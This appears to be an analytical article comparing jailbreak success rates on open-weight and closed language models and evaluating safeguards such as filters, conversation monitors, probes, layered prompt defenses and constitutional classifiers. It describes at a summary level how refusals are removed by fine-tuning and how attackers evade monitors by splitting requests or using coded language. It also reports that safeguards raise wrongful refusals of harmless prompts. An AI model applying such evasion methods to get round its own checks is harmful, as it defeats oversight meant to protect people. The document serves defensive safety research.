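When a developer publishes the weights of a model it previously offered only through its own service, the same attack on the bare model will succeed just as often as before, because the parameters are the same. But whoever runs a downloaded copy, rather than the developer, controls that copy's other defenses.

| What affects harmful output | Closed model | Open-weight model |
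|---|---|---|
| Safety training before release | the developer decides | the developer decides |
| Filters between the user and the model | the developer can apply them to everyone | whoever runs the model can leave them off |
| Later changes to the weights | the developer decides | anyone with a copy can make them |

GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (August 2026), a survey of current practice, lists user monitoring and access restrictions among the deployment safeguards. These safeguards become optional once the weights are released, while those in the model itself remain until someone alters it.

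Openness may also affect how much safety training a developer does. Developers may do less if they expect customers to add filters, which is how Chang and colleagues explain Meta's high rate. But they may also be more careful if they know they can't withdraw a model after releasing its weights.

A headline such as CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (October 2026) could therefore mean that these models have weaker training, that they usually run without filters, or that people can alter them. Only weaker training would raise the baseline harm rate.

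### Cisco's two groups of models

Cisco tested both open-weight and frontier models with the same five families of strategy, so its two studies are the obvious ones to compare. The table shows the results for each group.

| | Open-weight models | Closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Published | November 2025 | May 2026 |
| Models | 8 | 15 |
| Developers | 8 | 5 |
| Mean multi-turn ASR (%) | 64.2 | 27.5 |
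| Mean if each developer counts equally (%) | 64.2 | 38.7 |
| Median multi-turn ASR (%) | 66.9 | 16.2 |
| Range of multi-turn ASR (%) | 25.9 to 92.8 | 7.9 to 88.3 |
| Mean single-turn ASR (%) | 13.1 | at least 17.4 |

The means differ by about 37 percentage points, but the ranges overlap. The open-weight model has the higher multi-turn rate in 105 of the 120 possible pairings of an open-weight model with a closed one.

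The size of the gap depends on which closed models Cisco included. Nine of the 15 come from Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models had fairly low rates, and only one comes from Google, with a rate of 73.35%. If each developer counts equally, the gap shrinks to about 26 points.

In the single-turn results, the closed models had the higher mean rate. Conley and Chang give enough figures to show that it was at least 17.4%, compared with 13.1% for the open-weight models. Amazon's three Nova models account for most of this. The single-turn results support the conclusion that closed models are less safe about as well as the multi-turn results support the opposite conclusion.

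Only OpenAI and Google have models in both groups, and their results conflict. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20b had a multi-turn rate 15 to 27 points higher than those of the company's four closed models. Google's open-weight Gemma 3 1B had a rate 47 points lower than that of the closed Gemini 3 Pro. Neither comparison isolates the effect of releasing the weights, because the models also differ in size, age and training, and Gemma 3 1B may have been too weak to give many harmful answers.

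The tests also used different prompts, and Cisco published them six months apart. They may have used different attacking models, and their percentages may be based on different units. Mistral Large 2, which had the highest rate among the open-weight models, was released in July 2024, well before GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6.

Conley and Chang describe their analysis as "comparative rather than causal", and that caution applies even more to a comparison across the two studies. According to Digit.fyi, Cisco concluded that the weakness persists "whether the weights are public or proprietary", so it doesn't attribute the weakness to openness either.

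### Tests that treat every model alike

Running the same test on many models at the same time avoids several of these problems. In December 2026, the evaluation company Arena published such a test of 15 open-weight models, which 凤凰网's Chinese news report *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026) describes. Arena picked 735 dangerous requests about cyberattacks, fraud and invasions of privacy from 180,000 real conversations between people and AI. Each model worked on each request five times as an agent, in an environment cut off from the internet, and other models judged whether it had helped.

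The open-weight models in Arena's test complied in about 15% of runs on average. Rates ranged from 3.6% for Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small to 44.2% for MiniMax's M3.1 Flash, a twelvefold difference, so being open-weight is a poor guide to how often a model will comply. These aren't multi-turn rates, because the test had no live follow-up messages, and Arena has not yet run it on closed models.

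Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026) is better suited to comparing open and closed models. The security company tested 54 models with single-turn and multi-turn jailbreaks that seek help with chemical or biological weapons. In November, a single attempt had a 1.4% to 6.2% chance of succeeding against three new closed models from OpenAI and Google. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reports that open models did worst in the tracker, but that report is about how models behave as autonomous agents.

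Gray Swan also runs public competitions in which people attack models without knowing which ones they are. In November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages, and 2.8% of these got a model to break its rules. Among the 24 models that Gray Swan ranked, the rate per message ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which belongs to the same family as the open-weight Nemotron 3 Ultra. This gap is consistent with open-weight models being easier to break, but two models are too few to establish that.

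Even when every model faces the same attacks, the comparison may not isolate the effect of releasing the weights. Gray Swan measures how well a model's safeguards hold, and a closed model's safeguards may include filters as well as training.

### Did the model refuse, or did a filter?

When a closed model's service declines a request, an outside tester often can't tell why. The model may have refused, a filter may have blocked the message before it reached the model, or a filter may have withheld a harmful reply the model wrote. All three count as failed attacks.

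Suppose a model has a baseline harm rate $b$, and filters stop a share $f$ of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. The measured rate is then

$$m = b(1-f).$$

If testers measure a 12% attack success rate, the baseline could be 12% with no filters, 24% with filters that stop half of the otherwise successful attacks, or 60% with filters that stop four-fifths. Filters would have had to stop about 57% of the otherwise successful attacks on the closed models to explain the whole gap between Cisco's two means. Nobody has shown that filters stopped that many, and Conley and Chang say they measured the base models.

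Filters may also have affected the open-weight results of Chang and colleagues and of Young, who could not rule them out. If so, the open-weight models are less safe than they look, and the true gap between Cisco's groups is larger than the measured one.

An empty reply or an error message suggests that a filter intervened, as with Claude Fable 5 in Franco's test, while a refusal that discusses the request suggests that the model itself refused. These signs aren't fully reliable, because a filter can also send a prepared message that reads like a model's refusal.

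With an open-weight model, testers can remove the filter to see what changes. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) compared two setups of the same model in August 2026. One used the developer's service, with its filter and the model's reasoning switched on. The other used the official weights on another company's servers, with neither. Because both changed, a difference between the setups can't be attributed to the filter alone. Testing all four combinations of filter and reasoning on the same servers would separate the effects, but only the developer can run that experiment on a closed model.

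### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

On December 1, 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis launched a safety index covering 56 models. To simulate what a motivated attacker would face, the company tests closed models through their developers' own endpoints and runs open-weight models locally, without safety classifiers, according to its *Toward a safer future* (2026).

Testing closed models with their filters on and open-weight models without filters is a sensible way to compare what attackers can get, since an attacker usually can't avoid a closed model's filters but can leave them off an open-weight model. However, it compares safety training poorly, because a closed model with weak training and a good filter could appear safer than an open-weight model that refuses more often on its own.

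The index separates refusals by a provider's interface from refusals by the model. This shows how much the provider relies on filters, but it can't fully recover the model's baseline harm rate, which is its rate without them. In a hypothetical example, testers send 100 harmful requests to a closed model. A filter blocks 60 before they reach the model, which refuses 30 of the rest and answers 10. The baseline harm rate could be anywhere from 10%, if the model would have refused all 60 blocked requests, to 70%, if it would have answered them all.

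The rate is 25% among the 40 requests that reached the model, but this may not be the rate without the filter, because the 60 blocked requests were not a random sample. The rate without the filter would be lower than 25% if the filter caught the most obvious requests, since the model might have refused most of those too, and higher if it caught requests in areas where the model's training is weak.

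The index score combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless requests that it answers, and gives refusals more weight, so it isn't a harm rate either. The harmless requests cover the same subjects as the harmful ones, so a model can't get the top score by refusing everything. For now, the index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, such as help with weapons or child abuse, and leaves out subjects where the right answer is a matter of judgment.

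The score comes from four public tests and one that Artificial Analysis wrote, which checks whether refusals hold under "common adversarial techniques". The company's summary does not describe these techniques as multi-turn attacks and leaves more sophisticated ones for later versions. The index therefore can't replace a multi-turn test of open-weight and closed models.

### What someone with the weights can change

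People who hold a model's weights can train it further, and some do this to remove its refusals, a practice known as "abliteration". *Guardrails Under Test* (*CTC Sentinel*, July 2026), an article on terrorist misuse, tests open-weight models altered in this way, among others.

Researchers also remove refusals for ordinary studies. Panfilov and colleagues trained 22 open-weight models to stop refusing before using them as attackers, and Franco's attackers were versions of two Qwen models without safety restrictions. If a research team can do this routinely when preparing a study, refusals are unlikely to stop a determined person who has the weights.

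Some models comply with harmful requests without being modified. In the joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3, published by the US standards agency NIST, the model's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop cyberattacks as an agent. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, looked much safer in Arena's test, complying in 8.4% of runs, the second-lowest rate of the 15 models. But when FAR.AI attacked the built-in safeguards of two models in 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro's rate of harmful answers rose from 0.3% for direct requests to as much as 99.4% (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026, *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*). *Security Stress Test* found DeepSeek V4 Pro's safeguards similarly brittle.

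When someone finds a way to bypass a closed model's safeguards, its developer can change the model or its filters for everyone. If the model is open-weight, the developer can publish a safer version but can't make anyone switch to it. *Security Stress Test* points out that a bypass for a released model can keep working indefinitely once people share it.

### How dangerous could an altered model be?

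Once a model's refusals are gone, its abilities become the main limit on the harm it can help with. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI tried to estimate this limit before releasing GPT-OSS in August 2025. OpenAI did what a capable attacker might do and trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, OpenAI used tasks related to creating threats and let the model browse the web. For cybersecurity, it trained the model as a coding agent on hacking exercises.

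Even after this training, GPT-OSS did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model below the company's "High" capability level in both subjects. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release GPT-OSS.

The study is good evidence about one model at one time, but weak evidence about the open-weight models of 2026, which are far more capable. In July 2026, the British institute AISI tested models on 70 narrow hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as a closed model from five months earlier. In 2025, AISI had estimated that open-weight models lagged closed ones by 6 to 10 months.

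The most recent result is more worrying. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026) reported that Moonshot AI's open-weight model matched Anthropic's closed model from June on three new simulated networks, though neither completed the hardest one. A study like OpenAI's would now start from a much higher level of ability, before any malicious training.

Developers can also limit what a model learns. Moonshot cut hacking data before it released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). This should be harder to undo than a refusal, because someone who wants the missing skill has to teach it to the model. But people with the right data can do that, as OpenAI's researchers tried to do with GPT-OSS. AISI's result also suggests that Kimi K3.1 Pro kept a good deal of hacking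 ability.

### Why a conversational harm rate is too low for someone with the weights

A multi-turn test measures an unaltered model. The attack success rate depends on both how likely the model is to comply and whether it can give a usable answer. If someone removes the model's refusals, it will comply nearly 100% of the time.

Removing refusals can raise the rate most for the models that look safest. In the earlier example of two models with attack success rates of 30% and 33%, the larger model was more capable but refused more often. If someone removes the refusals without damaging the models' abilities, the rates rise to about 50% for the smaller model and 95% for the larger one. The larger model's rate rises more because its safety training had been preventing more harmful output.

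People with the weights have other advantages that attackers in most tests lack. No provider can suspend their accounts or notice suspicious requests, and only computing costs limit the number of attempts. They can also practice on their own copy, which probably explains most of the success that Park and colleagues' attackers had against GPT-OSS-20b. Only one person has to alter a model, since others can then download the altered version.

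For people who modify the model, the published multi-turn rate is closer to a minimum than an estimate. It is a better estimate for people who use the model as released, including customers of a company that builds a chatbot on it.

### The case for open weights

The properties that make open-weight models hard to control also make them easier to study and protect. Outside researchers can examine the model's internals and change one thing at a time, which they can't do with a closed model unless its developer gives them access. Bullwinkel and colleagues needed access to Llama-3-8B's internal representations to see how conversation history affected them. Guo, Rahman and their colleagues needed weights they could train in order to measure the effect of safety training on multi-turn attacks.

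Tests of open-weight models are also easier to repeat. Anyone who keeps a copy of the weights can test the unchanged model again years later with a better attacker or judge. The developer of a closed model can change its filters or retire the model, and then nobody outside the company can check an old result.

AISI warns that developers can't recall a released model, but it also lists private hosting, adaptation to specific tasks, open collaboration and safety research among the benefits of open weights. Private hosting lets a hospital, for example, use a model without sending patients' messages to another company. Chang and colleagues note that people who run open-weight models can train them to resist attacks better. These operators can also add filters suited to their own users, and test the model with and without each filter to see how much it helps.

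## Where do external safeguards lower the rate most?

External safeguards lower the rate of harmful output by the most percentage points on the models that fail most often, which in published multi-turn tests are mainly open-weight ones. The reduction is usually smaller on capable closed models, but each successful attack prevented there may be much more serious. Safeguards help less when attackers can keep trying or when the safeguard misses the same requests that the model fails to refuse, and they don't help at all against someone who runs the model without them.

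### Four kinds of safeguard

Suppose the bookshop doesn't want to rely only on the training of its chat assistant. It has four main options.

An external safeguard can add an instruction to the text the model receives, such as a reminder after every customer message not to reveal a story's ending. This takes almost no extra work, but it works only if the model follows the instruction, and a customer can write messages that argue against it.

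An input filter checks the customer's message before the model receives it and blocks the message if it looks harmful. The filter is usually a classifier or another language model.

An output filter checks the model's reply before the customer receives it, so it can catch a harmful reply whatever prompts led to it. Some filters check the reply as the model writes it and can stop it partway.

After each turn, a conversation monitor reads all the messages and replies so far and scores the conversation. If the score passes a threshold, the shop can block the reply, end the chat or ask a person to look at it.

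Developers can combine an external monitor with the main model's own judgment. *SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues* (2025) uses a small model to monitor the conversation and attach a warning to the user's message when it detects a risk. The main model then decides whether to answer.

### Why checking one message at a time isn't enough

In the bookshop example, the customer's last message is only a question about who is left. An input filter that checks only that message finds nothing to block. If the assistant replies "The gardener", an output filter that checks only the reply can't detect that it gives away the ending.

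Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, define this kind of failure formally. Let $g(t_i)$ be the risk score of turn $i$ on its own, and let $G(t_i \mid S_{i-1})$ be its score given the conversation before it. A harmful conversation gets past a filter with threshold $\tau$, but not past a conversation monitor with threshold $\theta$, if

$$\max_i g(t_i) < \tau \quad \text{and} \quad \max_i G(t_i \mid S_{i-1}) \ge \theta.$$

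The same gap affects privacy. A model may refuse to identify a person but, over a conversation, reveal several harmless-looking facts that together identify them.

Context also reduces false alarms. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) tested one detector on recorded conversations, with and without the earlier user messages. It counted a conversation as flagged if the detector classified any turn as harmful.

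| Detector input | Harmful conversations missed (%) | Harmless conversations flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Current message only | 6.3 | 51.2 |
| Current and earlier messages | 4.2 | 22.0 |

The percentages are consistent with a test of 142 harmful and 82 harmless conversations. If so, the detector missed nine harmful conversations without the history and six with it, a difference that could easily be chance. False alarms fell from 42 to 18 with the history, which is a much clearer improvement. A question that looks alarming on its own may be innocent when read after the earlier messages.

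Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, found a clearer gain in detection when monitors read the whole conversation. They tested monitors on conversations in which a user splits a harmful task into 3 to 13 requests to an AI agent. With thresholds that flagged at most 10% of harmless conversations, a monitor that read the whole conversation caught 95.6% of the harmful ones, compared with 78.4% for a monitor that read only the agent's current message. However, a language model wrote the agent's side of every conversation, and no attacker was trying to evade the monitors.

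A conversation monitor can be small. *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* reports that a small model, reading each request together with the earlier ones, defended against 93% of split attacks, with 90% lower costs and half the delay. The paper calls the problem "surprisingly easy", but that may be true only for this kind of attack. Pramod and colleagues tried the paper's monitor prompts on prompt injection, where the harmful instruction comes from material the agent reads, and the main version did little better than guessing. Monitors that judged the agent's actions rather than the content of the messages worked well on both kinds of attack.

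Test results can also make a monitor look better than it is. Mishra and colleagues point out that in the version of CoSafe they used, every harmful conversation has three user messages and every harmless one has only one, so a program that just counted messages would get a perfect score. They also found that Llama Guard 3-1B's score for separating harmful from harmless conversations fell from about 1.0 on their synthetic data to 0.695 on attacks written by people, on a scale where 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

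### False alarms and computing costs

A false-alarm rate of 10% would be far too high for most chatbots because attacks are rare. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 conversations are attacks. A monitor that caught 95.6% of the attacks and flagged 10% of the other conversations would produce about 96 correct flags and 9,990 false ones, so fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct. The operator could raise the threshold, though the monitor would then miss more attacks, or send flagged conversations to a more accurate second check.

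Some flags also add no protection because the agent has already refused. Pramod and colleagues made versions of the harmful conversations in which the agent refused at the first harmful step, and most of the monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these. Monitors also tended to flag conversations too early, often while the agent was doing preparatory work that was not harmful in itself. An early flag can prevent harm, but it interrupts people who would never have asked for anything harmful.

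Cybersecurity is especially difficult because attackers and defenders ask similar questions. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors for Google's models on requests for help with cyberattacks. One monitor was the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash with a detection prompt. Another was a probe, a small classifier that reads the internal activations the chat model already produces as it processes text.

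| Monitor result | Gemini 2.5 Flash (%) | Selected probe (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Short attacks missed | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Multi-turn attacks missed | 13.5 | 26.3 |
| Harmless short security requests flagged | 14.1 | 6.7 |
| Harmless multi-turn security chats flagged | 19.7 | 11.5 |
| Ordinary short requests flagged | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The probe missed about three times as many multi-turn attacks as short ones, so reading the whole conversation isn't enough by itself to catch them reliably. Both monitors rarely flagged ordinary requests but often flagged legitimate security work, so such a monitor would be much less disruptive in a general chatbot than in a service for security professionals.

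Monitoring also takes computing power. A monitor that rereads the full conversation after every turn processes a total of $n(n+1)/2$ turns after $n$ turns. If the turns are equally long, a ten-turn conversation requires processing 55 turns' worth of text, compared with 10 if the monitor read each turn once. Storing earlier computations can avoid some of this work.

Shortening the conversation first also reduces the compute a monitor needs. Kim (2026), in *Defensive M2S*, trained monitors on conversations compressed into a single message. The best one caught 93.8% of attacks in a multi-turn test while processing an average of 173 tokens per conversation instead of 3,231. The detection rate doesn't measure false alarms.

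Probes are cheaper still, and Kramár and colleagues estimate that theirs cost less than one ten-thousandth as much as a language-model monitor. When they sent only the roughly 8% of requests on which the probe was unsure to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combined system cost about one-fiftieth as much as Gemini 2.5 Flash alone. Its error rate was slightly lower, but the difference was within the uncertainty. Google has since used probes of this kind in its public Gemini services. Kramár and colleagues say their methods do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

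### What an 80% reduction is worth

A safeguard that stops a share $f$ of the attacks that would otherwise succeed lowers a baseline harm rate $b$ to $b(1-f)$, a reduction of $bf$. For the same $f$, a safeguard therefore lowers the rate by more percentage points on a model with a higher baseline.

If a safeguard stops the same share of successful attacks on every model, it lowers the rate most for the models with the highest rates. Cisco measured multi-turn attack success rates of 92.78% for Mistral Large 2 and 11.16% for Claude Opus 4.5. A safeguard that stopped 80% of those successes would lower Mistral Large 2's rate by 74 percentage points, to about 18.6%, and Claude Opus 4.5's by 9 points, to about 2.2%. Even with the safeguard, Mistral Large 2 would have a higher rate than Claude Opus 4.5 without it.

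This calculation requires the share of *successful* attacks that the safeguard stops, but tests of filters and monitors usually report the share of *all* attacks that they catch. The two shares are equal only if the safeguard catches attacks that succeed against the model at the same rate as attacks the model refuses.

Suppose a safeguard catches 80 of every 100 attacks. If its mistakes are independent of the model's, it stops 80% of the attacks that get past the model. The remaining rate of harmful output is higher if the two tend to fail on the same attacks, and lower if they tend to fail on different ones. The table shows the full range.

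| Baseline (%) | Failures overlap as little as possible (%) | Independent failures (%) | Failures overlap as much as possible (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92.78 | 12.8 | 18.6 | 20.0 |
| 11.16 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 11.2 |

The overlap between the attacks that the safeguard misses and those that beat the model makes little difference for the model with the high baseline, because almost every missed attack will succeed anyway. But it determines how much harm the safeguard prevents for the more resistant model. If all the attacks that beat that model are among the 20 of 100 that the safeguard misses, the safeguard catches 80% of attacks without preventing any harm.

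Some attacks that get past the model will probably also get past an external filter, since wording that hides a harmful purpose from the model may also hide it from the filter. This may happen more often if the filter is a similar model with similar training.

### A layered defense against repeated attempts

In November 2026, Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026), in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, tested several safeguards on two small open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Their layered defense works in three steps:

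1. It puts markers around the user's message and tells the model to treat everything inside them as data, not as instructions.
2. It adds a reminder of the model's safety obligations after the message.
3. It gives the finished reply to the same model in a new context and asks whether the reply is harmful. If the answer is yes, it replaces the reply with a refusal.

The attacks used 300 HarmBench requests, and a HarmBench classifier judged the replies. In the fixed test, each model received each request once. In the adaptive test, the language model Mistral-7B wrote up to ten prompts per request and stopped at the first success. It used the earlier replies to revise its prompts. The table shows attack success rates per request.

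| Defense | Qwen, fixed (%) | Qwen, adaptive (%) | Llama, fixed (%) | Llama, adaptive (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0 | 74.3 | 21.7 | 47.7 |
| Safety reminder only | 23.3 | 60.3 | 8.0 | 16.3 |
| Markers only | 20.3 | 56.7 | 7.0 | 31.3 |
| Layered defense | 9.7 | 45.0 | 4.0 | 11.7 |

The layered defense had the lowest rate in every test, although its lead over the reminder on Llama under adaptive attack could be due to chance. On Qwen, it prevented about 71% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded in the fixed test, but only 39% in the adaptive test. The reduction in percentage points was slightly larger in the adaptive test (29 compared with 24) because the baseline rate was much higher.

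Most of the difference between the two tests seems to come from repeated attempts. On a sample of 100 requests to Qwen, the defense lowered the rate from 33% to 11% in the fixed test and from 72% to 48% in the adaptive one. Bayoumi and colleagues then reran the adaptive test without showing the attacker any replies, telling it only that each try had failed. The rates were 70% without the defense and 41% with it, so reading the replies added little.

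Simple arithmetic gives a similar result. If each try on Qwen had an independent 34.0% chance of success without the defense and a 9.7% chance with it, the chance of at least one success in ten tries would be 98% without it and 64% with it. The defense would then prevent about 35% of successes, compared with 71% on a single try. Testers should therefore measure a safeguard with the same attack budget as the baseline.

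Bayoumi and colleagues describe the ten tries as a single conversation, but they probably used a repeated-attempt attack. Their attack follows PAIR, which is of that kind, and they don't indicate that the target kept a history. Papers in this field often use these labels loosely. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026), for example, lists PAIR among multi-turn attacks. Because the tries were probably separate, the results don't show how well the layered defense would withstand a real multi-turn attack. The defense's final check reads only one reply, so it could miss harmful content that the model spreads over several.

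### Evidence that safeguards fail together

In the same study, 73% of the requests that beat the markers under adaptive attack on Qwen also beat the safety reminder. Bayoumi and colleagues take this as a sign that the two share a weakness. But the reminder failed on 60.3% of all requests, so the overlap would have been about 60% even if the two failed independently.

An earlier version of the layered defense used a classifier to decide which requests needed protection, and the classifier passed 116 of the 300 harmful requests as safe. Those 116 accounted for 73% of the successful attacks. If that figure is for Qwen, about half of the requests that the classifier missed succeeded, compared with 34% of all requests when the model had no defense. The classifier seems to have missed many of the requests that the model was also bad at refusing.

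Using different kinds of checks can reduce this overlap. The fixed attack success rate on Qwen was 18.3% with the markers and reminder but no final check, only slightly below the 20.3% with markers alone. Adding the final check on the reply lowered it to 9.7%. This check helped because it didn't depend on the model following an instruction while reading the attacker's text. It still depends on the model's ability to recognize harm, which may be why the layered defense worked much better on Llama than on Qwen.

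### What the layered defense costs

The final check adds little computation, since it reads the reply and produces one word. The larger drawback is that, as the harm rate falls, the models refuse more honest users, which also happens with safety training. Bayoumi and colleagues found that refusals of the 250 safe but dangerous-sounding prompts in XSTest rose from 9.6% to 19.6% for Qwen and from 8.0% to 25.6% for Llama.

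Ordinary users would see fewer wrongful refusals, because most of their requests don't resemble harmful ones. The added instructions caused most of the wrongful refusals in the study, while the final check caused only 16 of Qwen's 49 and 4 of Llama's 64. A deployer might get a better balance by keeping the final check and using milder instructions, although the study didn't test that combination.

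Stronger attackers would probably do better than Mistral-7B did. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defenses and beat most of them more than 90% of the time. They used optimization programs and human testers to search for prompts that worked. This is closer to a repeated-attempt attack, so Chang and colleagues' description of the attacks as "adaptive multi-turn strategies" is misleading. Some of the 12 defenses were training methods rather than external safeguards.

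### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are among the best-tested external safeguards. They are filters trained on synthetic examples based on a written set of rules, or constitution. The versions described here cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The first version of Anthropic's classifiers used separate input and output filters. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the filters raised the refusal rate on 5,000 ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals, and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

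*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found two weaknesses in this design. Attackers could scatter a request through harmless-looking text to get it past the input filter, or get the model to answer in coded language that looked harmless when read without the question. These disguises also made the model less capable. Two of them lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions from 74.2% to 49% and 32.3%. A filter that attackers can evade may therefore still make the answers they get less useful.

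To fix these weaknesses, Cunningham and colleagues used an exchange classifier, which evaluates the reply in the context of the conversation as the model generates it. They then reduced the computation the system needed in two steps. The final version, tested on Claude Sonnet 4.5, uses a probe to check all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a second classifier, whose score is combined with the probe's at nearly equal weight. The probe's and classifier's errors were less similar than those of two ordinary classifiers, so together they caught more attacks.

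Cunningham and colleagues paid people to attack each system. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Attack queries | Ordinary traffic refused (%) | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073 | 100 |
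| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038 | 150 |
| Two-stage classifier | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036 | 27.8 |
| Probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050 | 3.5 |

The final system refused about one in 2,000 ordinary requests. Some of those refusals may have been correct, so the rate of wrongful refusals is probably lower. If the older filters in this comparison added 23.7% to the cost of running the model, as reported for the first version, the final system would add less than 1%.

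The evidence that it is also more secure is weaker. At the older system's rate, testers would have found an average of 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, and one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Cunningham and colleagues also changed some of the questions and the payments between tests. In 1,736 hours, no tester found an attack that got the final system to answer all eight questions. Experts outside the paid program found such attacks on the two-stage system, with considerable effort and automated tools.

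Because these counts are not attack success rates, they can't be compared with Cisco's percentages. The closest figure is about 1.4%, the attack success rate against a probe alone in a separate test on about 7,000 recorded jailbreak exchanges. The attackers had not written those exchanges to beat the probe, so an attacker who adapted to it would probably succeed more often. Neither test has separate results for multi-turn attacks.

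### Who gains the most

External safeguards lower the rate by the most percentage points for honest companies that deploy models with high baselines, especially open-weight models whose developers leave safeguards to the deployer. A company can put the layered defense in front of such a model without any training. If it has the weights and the expertise, it can also train a probe on the model's activations, which a customer of a closed model normally can't do. The difference between Qwen and Llama shows why the company should test the safeguard on the model it plans to use.

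For capable closed models, the percentage-point drop in the attack success rate can be a poor guide to a safeguard's value. In the earlier example, cutting the rate by 80% lowered it by about 74 points for Mistral Large 2 and 9 for Claude Opus 4.5. With the same number of attacks on each model, the smaller drop would prevent more harm if each successful attack on Claude did more than about eight times as much damage as one on Mistral. That is plausible if the more capable model could give real help with a weapon and the weaker one could not.

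A narrow filter is often a good choice in such cases. Anthropic's classifiers refuse very little ordinary traffic, partly because few people ask about the subjects they cover. A filter for every kind of harm would have to judge many more borderline requests. Developers can also add a narrow filter to address a particular failure. In July 2026, Anthropic brought back Claude Fable 5 with a new classifier that blocks the jailbreak technique that led to US export controls "in over 99% of cases", as Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. That figure is for one known technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would block a new one.

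None of these gains apply to attackers who run open weights without the safeguard. If a share $u$ of attackers do this, the overall success rate is

$$b\,[1-(1-u)f].$$

A safeguard that blocks 80% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed lowers a baseline rate of 92.78% to 18.6% if every attacker has to go through it. If half of them run their own copy of the model without the safeguard, the rate is 55.7%. The most determined attackers are probably the most likely to run their own copy, so the average may understate how much serious misuse remains.
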